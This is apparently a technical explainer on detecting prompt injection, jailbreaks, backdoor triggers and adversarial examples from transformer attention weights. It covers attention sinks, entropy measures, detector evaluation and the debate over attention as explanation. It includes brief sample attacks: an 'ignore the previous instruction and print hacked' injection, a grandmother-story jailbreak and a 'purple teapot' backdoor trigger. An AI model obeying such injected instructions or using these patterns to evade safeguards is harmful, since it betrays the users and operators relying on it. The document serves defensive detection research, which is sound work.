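# Detecting adversarial inputs from attention in transformers: sparse, dense and spectral signals

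## Attention weights, attention heads and the kinds of adversarial input

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes how much to draw on each token available to it. These shares are called attention weights. Anyone with access to a model's internals can record them, and security researchers have used them to look for adversarial inputs, which are text or images constructed to make a model misbehave. An attack that looks harmless to a reader may still change the attention weights in a detectable way. Whether it does, and what such a change would prove, depends on how the weights are computed and on what counts as an attack.

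### How a head computes its weights

Most of a transformer processes each token separately. MIT's *Transformers*, a chapter of course notes, describes stages that process each chunk of the input independently and identically, and attention layers that mix information across the chunks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that attention is the only component within a layer that takes in information from other tokens. So if a sentence buried in an email changes what a model writes at the end of its prompt, its influence has passed through attention, which is the basic reason to look there for signs of adversarial input.

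A transformer has a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-3 model and 96 in the largest. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and compute their own attention weights from their own learned parameters. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) examines a version of BERT, an early Google language model, with 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model often used in this research, has 336. For each input, each head produces one attention pattern, a matrix with a row and a column for every token. A prompt of 2,000 tokens therefore gives Qwen2-1.5B more than a billion entries, too many to inspect directly. Researchers have to reduce them to a few numbers, and their results depend heavily on which numbers they choose.

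Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave the formula that each head follows:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents the token as a receiver of information, the key represents it as a possible source for other tokens, and the value holds the information it would supply to them. Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of a query or key.

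The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which grows as the two vectors point in more similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps these scores in a manageable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the softmax's gradient almost zero. In their model d was 64, so the divisor was 8. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the total for its row. The result is the attention pattern, whose rows each sum to 1. Multiplying this pattern by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors.

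In an example with made-up numbers, a head with d = 4 (so √d = 2) processes the three tokens "Cats sleep often", and the query for "often" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| sleep | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| often | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

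The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. If the value vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the head's output for "often" is about (9.1, 3.3), most of which comes from "Cats".

Because the weights in a row must sum to 1, each weight depends on the scores of all the tokens in that row. If a fourth token with a scaled score of 2 is inserted before "often" and the other scores stay the same, the weight on "Cats" falls from 0.67 to 0.40. Adding text to a prompt therefore takes weight away from the text already there, whether the addition is hostile or harmless, and any comparison between attacks and ordinary inputs must account for this.

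### The causal mask

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which would be a trivial exercise if it could look at the answer. The causal mask prevents this. Before the softmax, the head replaces every score that links a token to a later one with −∞, and the exponential of −∞ is zero. All the entries above the diagonal vanish and the matrix becomes lower triangular. If the scaled scores in the second row are 1 and 0, the pattern for the example is:

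| | Cats | sleep | often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cats** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **sleep** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **often** | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can also attend to the first. In trained models, the first token often acts as an attention sink, drawing a large share of the weight regardless of its content. Only the last token's row of attention weights covers the entire prompt, and the model predicts its first output token from that position. For both reasons, several detectors use only that row.

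Not all transformers have a mask. The original design of Vaswani and colleagues paired a decoder, which masks later positions, with an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other. GPT-type language models descend from the decoder. BERT is an encoder, and *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) describes how its tokens relate to one another in both directions without a mask. Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, generally have no mask either, since patches have no reading order to preserve. In these unmasked models, every entry in the attention matrix can be non-zero. A measure of how widely a token spreads its weight therefore means something different in the two families, since the fifth token in a GPT-type model can attend to at most five positions, however long the text.

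### Four kinds of adversarial input

The four kinds of attack differ in what the attacker controls and in which inputs should count as benign for a fair comparison. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides common definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Prompt injection places an instruction in data or user text to replace the task the model was given. It exploits the fact that an application joins untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack more formally. An application has an instruction and some data for a target task. The attacker inserts or modifies data so that it contains a separator and an injected instruction, and the application carries out the injected task instead. In the paper's example, the instruction asks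 for the attitude of a sentence, but the sentence is replaced by a request to ignore the previous instruction and print "hacked". An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives from an outside source, such as a web page or an email.

The benign counterpart is the same instruction with data that contains no injected instruction. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) had 272 attack emails and no harmless ones, so they prompted a language model to rewrite each email, removing the injection and keeping the surrounding content. Pairs like these make it hard for a detector to succeed by recognising the topic. However, Kawasaki and Lee caution against treating the resulting dataset as a realistic sample.

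A jailbreak makes a model give answers it was trained to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal how a certain film ends. A user asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother recounts the plot, and the chatbot tells the ending. The "benign" inputs compared with this jailbreak could be ordinary requests, such as a question about the film's cast, or the forbidden request in its plain form, which the model refuses. If attention differs between the jailbreak and ordinary requests, the forbidden subject matter may be the only reason. Comparing the jailbreak with the plain request isolates the effect of the bedtime story, but the plain request isn't really benign, and a safety filter might be right to flag both.

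Usage is looser than these definitions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, counts any case where user prompts alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways as prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, which would include most jailbreaks. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that OWASP tied the term closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and by 2025 had shifted to distinguishing direct from indirect injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct techniques that can each assist the other. A dataset's label is therefore not enough to establish which kinds of attack it contains. The size of the practical risk is also a little unclear. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's list of risks for the third year running in August 2026, but recorded incidents remain relatively few, according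 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

A backdoor trigger is a phrase or image pattern that switches on behaviour planted in a model during training. For example, someone could tamper with a chatbot's training data so that it answers in rhyme whenever a question contains the words "purple teapot". Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output a label of the attacker's choosing. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would set it off by accident. Hung and colleagues stress that prompt injection, by contrast, needs no access to the training process. The right way to measure a trigger's effect is to give the same tampered model the same question with and without the trigger. Comparing a tampered model with a clean one measures the effects of the tampering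 as a whole and reveals little about the trigger.

The last kind, small alterations of text or images, belongs to what Vassilev and colleagues call adversarial examples, which are modified inputs that make a model misclassify or misbehave. Replacing one word of a film review with a near-synonym can switch a classifier's rating from positive to negative, even though a human reader sees no change in opinion. In an image, a shift in pixel values too slight to notice may make a model label a photograph of a cat as "dog". The obvious benign input for comparison is the unaltered original. A careful study also includes the original with random changes of the same size, because any disturbance of an input will move the attention weights a little.

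### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score and flags inputs whose scores fall on one side of a threshold. Attention Tracker, by Hung and colleagues, sums the attention weights from the last token to the instruction, averages that sum over a chosen set of heads, and flags the input when the average is below the threshold. Other detectors use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal values for inputs labelled as attacks or benign. Kawasaki and Lee trained one by logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on the last layer's vector for the final input token.

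At a given threshold, recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Loosening the threshold can raise both and never lowers either. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.

The AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random benign input. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and two benign inputs score 0.7 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score benign inputs above attacks.

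Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Kawasaki and Lee's version of InjecAgent, a test set for assistants that use software tools, contains 992 attacks and 16 benign inputs. A detector that flags everything would have a precision of 98% on it, with a false positive rate of 100%. A hypothetical detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a precision above 99% on the same set. If there were instead 16 attacks and 992 benign inputs, its precision would fall to about 13%, because it would catch about 14 attacks and raise about 99 false alarms.

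The AUROC does not shift with the mix of benign and adversarial inputs in this way, which is one reason researchers like it, but it can still make a detector look better than it is. With only 16 benign inputs, one false alarm moves the false positive rate by more than six percentage points, so a test set this small cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. That difference matters for a system that handles thousands of harmless emails a day.

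### Difference, detection, explanation

Papers in this area tend not to separate the claims that attention differs between attacks and benign inputs, that this difference can be used to detect attacks, and that it explains why attacks work. Hung and colleagues make all three claims. They observe that some heads shift weight from the original instruction to the injected one, base their detector, Attention Tracker, on that shift, and offer it as the reason models follow the injected instruction.

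To show that attention differs between adversarial and benign inputs, a study needs only a fair benign class and enough inputs to rule out chance, but the difference may be too small to detect attacks reliably. Suppose an attention measure is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes, and the means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 10,000 inputs in each class, the gap is about seven times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The AUROC would still be only 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

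A detector needs to be scored on inputs that its builders did not use for tuning, preferably from the setting where it will run, and its false positive rate needs to be acceptable to its users. Kawasaki and Lee ran Attention Tracker on five models. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset, a collection of short single-turn prompts, but only 0.57, close to chance, on AgentDojo, where the injections sit inside long tool outputs such as bank records. When Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on the separate scores of all the heads, using AgentDojo examples, the average AUROC on held-out examples rose to 0.94. Attention apparently did change under attack in AgentDojo, but Attention Tracker's average over its chosen heads did not capture the change. They had only 51 samples from AgentDojo, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

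An explanation asks for more than either. Hung and colleagues report that attacks with higher success rates draw more weight away from the instruction, which fits their account, but a correlation of this sort has other possible sources. The model might settle in an early layer which text to treat as its instruction, with the weights in later heads merely following. Telling these apart takes an intervention, such as an attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens and records how the output changes. If the model still prints "hacked" after the last token has lost all direct access to the injected text, then the weights between those two places were not what made the attack work, however reliably they gave it away. (Whether attention weights can serve as a faithful explanation of any output at all is a much older dispute.)

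## Sparse and dense attention, and the first token that absorbs weight

Researchers often summarize an attention pattern in a few numbers by measuring how widely each token spreads its weight. In sparse attention, most of the weight falls on a few tokens, and in dense attention it spreads over many. Any report that attacks make attention abnormally concentrated relies on such a measure. But ordinary prompts already produce very concentrated attention, mostly on the first token, and the measures also vary with prompt length.

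### Measuring concentration

For a row with attention weights p₁ to pₙ, the attention entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it rises as the weights become more even. The effective number of tokens, 2^H, is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. Top-k mass is the sum of the k largest weights, so top-1 mass is the largest weight.

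| Attention weights | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Top-1 mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 (the row for "often" in "Cats sleep often") | 1.19 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| The same row without its first token, rescaled to sum to 1 | 1.58 | 3.0 | 0.33 |

The measures can give conflicting results. A head that gives half its weight to one token and splits the rest evenly among 1,000 others looks sparse by its top-1 mass of 0.5 but not by its effective number of about 63.

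The last two lines of the table describe a single row. With the first token included it is about as sparse as a row can be, and without it the remaining weights are perfectly even. The entropy splits into two parts:

H = h(s) + (1 − s) H_rest

Here s is the weight on the first token, h(s) is the entropy of the two-way split between s and 1 − s, and H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling. With s = 0.97 and the rest spread evenly, this gives 0.19 + 0.03 × 1.58 = 0.24 bits. If the remaining 3% went to a single token, H would still be 0.19, so redistributing weight among the other three tokens can change the entropy by at most 0.05 bits. Lowering s to 0.90 and keeping the rest even would raise it to 0.63, so when the first token has most of the weight, entropy mainly measures that token's weight.

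### Prompt length

The entropy of an attention row over n tokens is at most log₂ n bits. Because the logarithm is concave, Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) is at most log₂ Σ pᵢ(1/pᵢ), which is log₂ n. Entropy reaches this maximum only when all the weights are equal. The maximum is 2 bits for 4 tokens, 6.6 for 100 and 11.0 for 2,000, and it rises by one bit each time the prompt doubles in length. Attack prompts are often longer than benign ones when someone has inserted text, and their attention will then tend to look denser simply because of their length.

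*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Petar Veličković and colleagues that attention cannot stay sharp on sufficiently long inputs, because the scores that enter the softmax have a bounded spread. For example, if one token's score exceeds every other score by 8, its weight is 0.75 in a row of 1,000 tokens but only 0.03 in a row of 100,000.

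The standard correction is to divide H by log₂ n, which puts every row on a scale from 0 to 1. With a causal mask, n has to be the number of tokens the row can attend to, so each row needs its own divisor. The correction can overcorrect for length. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over the last five tokens has an entropy of 2.32 bits at any length, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.35 at 100 tokens to 0.21 at 2,000, as though it had become sparser. Comparing attacks with benign prompts of the same length is safer than relying on the formula.

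### Sparse by design

A sparse attention pattern, which a model produces on a particular input, is different from a sparse-attention architecture, which restricts the available tokens on every input. With a sliding window, each token can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. In models that DeepSeek released in 2025, a small module scores the earlier tokens, and the model then computes attention over only the k highest-scoring ones. A window of 1,024 tokens caps the entropy at 10 bits and a selection of 2,048 caps it at 11, however long the prompt, but attention can still be quite dense within those limits. A window also changes the graph that spectral measures describe.

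Another approach replaces the softmax, which gives every available token some weight, with a function from the entmax family, which can assign weights of exactly zero. One such function sets each weight to max(0, zᵢ/2 − τ)², where zᵢ is the scaled score and τ is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For the scaled scores 2, 0 and 1 in "Cats sleep often", the softmax gave 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, while this function gives 0.83, 0 and 0.17. The same scores produce different weights, so a difference in entropy between two models may reflect only the functions they use rather than anything unusual in the input.

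### The attention sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run language models on endless text. Storing the keys and values of every past token takes too much memory, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. They tested this on Llama-2-13B with a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of possible next tokens over which a model's prediction is spread. Keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158, while keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 gave 5.40. The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60.

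Their explanation is that the softmax makes each row's weights sum to one, so even when no earlier token is relevant, the weight must go to some token, and the first is always available. Deleting the first token makes all the other weights rise sharply. *What Does BERT Look At?* had already described a similar concentration in BERT, on the token that separates two sentences.

Tokens other than the first can also be sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of enormous values in the vectors that pass between layers. In Llama-2-7B, at most four out of some 40,000 values stood out, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median. The tokens that carry these massive activations attract most of the attention in later layers. In Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, only the starting token carries them. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line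 break does too. In Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, other delimiters and some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of", also carry them. Excluding the first token from a measurement would therefore remove the sink in Llama-2-13B but leave a second one in Llama-2-7B.

To find out whether these values matter, the researchers overwrote them in a single layer of Llama-2-7B. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages over 100 other texts changed almost nothing. Evidently, the model needs these values as constants, and they contain very little information about the particular prompt.

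Later work has located the onset more precisely but has not found one mechanism for all models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that the weight on the first token in Llama-2-7B is low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2, exactly where the token's vector also jumps in length. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one input channel of one feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes tokens separately. But *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that each component of the GPT-2 mechanism is dispensable, because other models without it still have sinks.

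### When sinks appear

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a measure that later papers adopted. For each head, they average the weight on the first token over all rows, and they count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. The sink rate is the percentage of heads that qualify. On inputs of 64 tokens they found:

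| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

The subject of the text made a negligible difference across 17 domains, which helps in setting a stable baseline, but repetition does matter. In models of the Mistral and Llama type, identical tokens at the start of a sequence have identical vectors, so they all carry massive activations and the attention weight spreads across them. A detector that tracks the first token would therefore flag a harmless prompt of one repeated word as a severe anomaly.

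Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters to see what makes a sink appear. It emerged after one to two thousand training steps, and its position depended on the training data. When they always placed one fixed token in second or third position, the sink moved there. They also tested the softmax explanation by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without making the row sum to 1. The sink rate fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, then rose to 30.2% when they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1. At a billion parameters, the unnormalised sigmoid model had a sink rate of 2.5%, compared with 45.1% for the softmax model, and its predictions were only slightly worse. The requirement that weights sum to 1 is therefore a large part of the cause.

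### What the sink may be for

Xiao and colleagues explain why surplus weight exists, but not why there is so much of it. Barbero and colleagues propose that the large weight on the first token protects the model from over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes an average of other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and after many layers the vectors become hard to tell apart. Under a causal mask, the first token's vector contains nothing from the rest of the prompt, so weight placed on it mixes in no information from those other tokens.

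They support this with a bound on how much a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers. To compute it, they multiply the attention weights along each route from i to j, add up the products, and scale the sum by a constant that depends on the model. If every token gives 0.8 of its attention to the sink, a route that moves to a new token in each of three layers, with one head per layer, contributes at most 0.2³, or 0.008, to the sum. The bound grows with depth and prompt length, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should develop stronger sinks.

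The evidence on training length fits this explanation. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token sequences and much more common after training on longer ones. The evidence on model size is weaker. With a strict threshold of 0.8, the sink rate was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.3, had found a clear trend with size in only one of the five model families they examined. Size may affect the strength of sinks more than the number of heads that have one.

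In another test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model when they removed the special marker at the start of the text, as the theory predicts. But removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In their own small models trained with a marker always in first place, removing it cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in a similar way, the experiment cannot show whether the change spread further because the sink was gone or because the model was generally disrupted.

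They even call sinks necessary for effective learning over long contexts. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present strong evidence against this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They added a gate after the attention step, which multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. Gated and ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters performed about equally on a long-context test at 32,000 tokens, but after their context was extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

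A narrower version of the theory is still plausible. Most of the gate values were close to zero, so the gate gives a head a direct way to contribute almost nothing, and a model with a gate may not need a sink for that. One head in Gemma 7B shows the same kind of switching without a gate. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-sequence marker.

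Qiu and colleagues also tried gating only the value vectors. This reduced the largest activations from 1,053 to 125 but left the first token with 29.7% of the attention. They describe the first token's share as not reduced, although it fell by more than a third, and conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) by changing where the model normalises its vectors. They report that either sinks or massive activations can be suppressed without harming language modelling, and that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens.

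Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, find two kinds of sink in vision transformers that look the same in the attention pattern. In the first kind, the value vectors are close to zero and the head contributes almost nothing, while the second kind sends a shared signal to all the patches. Gating eliminated the detected sinks of the first kind and increased those of the second. The position of the main sink also varies, so there is no fixed column to delete. In the three models whose layers they compared, it was a special summary token in early layers and an image patch in later ones.

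### Checking a claim of abnormal concentration

Suppose jailbreaks raise the entropy of some head from 2.05 to 2.87 bits. A drop in the first token's weight from 0.8 to 0.7 would produce this increase if the remaining weight were spread evenly over 100 other tokens in both cases. The difference may be real, and even useful for detection, but it wouldn't show that attention had scattered across the user's words. Researchers can distinguish the two effects by finding the model's sinks on benign text, then reporting the sink's weight and the entropy of the remaining tokens separately. Even a real drop in sink weight doesn't have to come from an attack, since a prompt with more apostrophes would produce one in the Gemma head.

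Sink rates also depend on length. Gu and colleagues found that they fell as inputs grew, especially with strict thresholds, so they kept the length fixed. A benign control therefore needs as many tokens as the attack, with the added text in the same place. Xiao and colleagues found that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B give more weight to recent tokens, so in those layers an instruction near the end of a prompt will draw more weight than one near the beginning, whether or not it is malicious. Averages over all rows are also not comparable with figures for the last row alone.

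The chat template, the fixed markers and line breaks that software wraps around a user's message before the model processes it, is easier to overlook. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations in Mistral-7B sit on the first full stop when the text has no starting marker, and on the marker when there is one. A study that takes its benign prompts from a chat application but feeds in its attacks as raw text could therefore find a large difference in attention unrelated to the attacks. The template can also determine what the last attention row measures, because the final token of a formatted prompt often belongs to the template, not the user's message.

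A threshold tuned on one architecture may be meaningless on another. A first-token weight of 5% would be unusual in Qiu and colleagues' ordinary model but is normal in their gated one. In small models with a sliding window, Gu and colleagues found a sink on the first token only for rows close enough to reach it, so a long prompt has some rows with a sink and some without. When they trained models with an extra learned key in each head, the sink moved from the first token to that key, which corresponds to no token in the prompt. The recorded weights for such a model sum to less than 1 over the actual text, and applying an entropy formula to them without rescaling gives a value that can't be compared with those from other models.

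## Whether attention weights explain an output

When a model follows an instruction hidden in an email, and one head puts most of its weight on that instruction, the weight may not explain the model's output. This is true even if researchers have matched their prompts for length and template and set the attention sinks aside. Developers of text classifiers used to treat attention weights as explanations, shading the words with the largest weights and presenting the picture as the reason for a prediction. Since 2019, several groups have tested whether this is justified, mostly on models much simpler than today's.

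### The argument and its premises

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, identified two premises that should hold if attention weights explain predictions. The tokens with the largest weights should be the ones that mattered most to the output (the importance premise), and different weights should have produced a different output (the dependence premise). If both hold, it seems reasonable to say that the model gave its output because of what it attended to. One premise can also fail while the other holds. For example, a model may put its largest weights on the decisive words and still give the same output when someone moves the weight elsewhere, because other positions carry the same information.

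An explanation can also be convincing without being right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model works. This may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on the explanation. An attention heatmap that shades the injected sentence in an email dark red is very plausible, but that doesn't show it is faithful.

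Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against correct answers, since a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation. Tests of faithfulness need assumptions, such as that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse the assumptions they found in the literature. They object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes and will be wrong for some inputs, so a single counterexample is weak evidence against a method. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs.

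### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Most of Jain and Wallace's models had a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The LSTM turns each word into a vector that can hold information from the whole text. The attention layer gives each position one weight, and a final layer computes the prediction from the weighted average of the vectors. Jain and Wallace trained these models on ten datasets. Seven were for sorting texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital records into two classes, two were for answering questions, and one was for judging how two sentences relate logically. For comparison, they also trained models with a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own.

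To test the importance premise, they compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output after deleting the word. They summarised the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

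| Dataset | Weights and gradient, LSTM | Weights and gradient, word-by-word encoder | Weights and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

For the film reviews, a τ of 0.37 means that weights and gradients ranked just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since a long review contains many irrelevant words whose order is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace accept this but point out that gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than either did with the weights, even though noise should have lowered that agreement too.

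*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a more basic objection to this kind of test. Neely and colleagues argue that agreement between two measures is evidence of quality only if one of them is already nearly ideal. They also found little correlation among a range of such measures. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth, so their correlations show that attention weights measure something different from gradients, but not which measure is wrong.

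Their tests of the dependence premise keep the trained model fixed and overwrite its attention weights. In one test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. In another, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For example, the model scored one scathing film review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Judging by its weights, the word "waste" was largely responsible. Alternative weights that emphasized "was" also produced 0.01, and shuffling changed the score by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, they often found alternative weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as diabetic, where a few words were decisive and changing the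 weights changed the prediction.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the final layer would give the vectors at three positions raw scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 if each had all the weight. Any weighted average then scores between 3.9 and 4.1, giving a probability between 0.980 and 0.984, so the weights hardly matter. Such similar scores are likely when an LSTM has already spread the same information over every position. If the scores were 6, −1 and −1, putting 90% of the weight on the last position instead of the first, with 5% on each of the other two, would cut the probability from 0.995 to 0.34.

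### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but challenged the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component learned along with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced that component's output with arbitrary numbers, separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them.

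Wiegreffe and Pinter also disputed that an explanation has to be the only one possible. A committee that votes 7 to 2 could have reached the same decision with other votes, but the actual votes are still how it decided. But someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision learns little from a record of who voted for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter granted that if very different weights give the same prediction, looking at the weights does not show how the inputs led to it.

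They ran four tests on six of the two-class datasets, all with LSTM models. The simplest was to fix every attention weight at the same value and retrain, to check whether the dependence premise was worth testing on each dataset. On the two news datasets, F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because a model that does not need attention is weak evidence about whether attention explains outputs. One was the newsgroup dataset, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations.

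They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights barely changed between models on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They varied a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising.

They then looked for alternative weights that a real model would compute. They trained an adversarial model to match the original model's predictions while moving its weights away from the original ones, by minimising

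(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in weights)

over the whole training set. A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. For the film reviews, one such model reached a distance of 0.615, where the maximum is 0.693, and its F1 of 0.905 was as good as the original's 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this supports the claim that weights are easy to manipulate, although on most datasets they found less freedom than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

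Neither way of finding alternative weights fully settles the dependence premise. Jain and Wallace keep the model fixed but give it weights it might never compute. Wiegreffe and Pinter take their alternative weights from a different model that does compute them, but that model may have learned to reach the same predictions in a different way. If so, its weights should differ from the original's, and each set could be faithful to its own model. Their test is evidence against attention as an explanation only if we assume that models with the same predictions reach them in the same way.

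Their last test is relevant to the importance premise. They gave the attention weights from the trained LSTM model to a simple network that processes each word without its context, and kept those weights frozen while training the network on the task. If the weights pick out informative words, they should improve the network's performance.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
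| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

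The LSTM's weights helped on all four datasets. The adversarial weights did much worse on three, and on the film reviews they did far worse than equal weights. The exception was anaemia, where the adversarial weights had stayed closer to the original weights.

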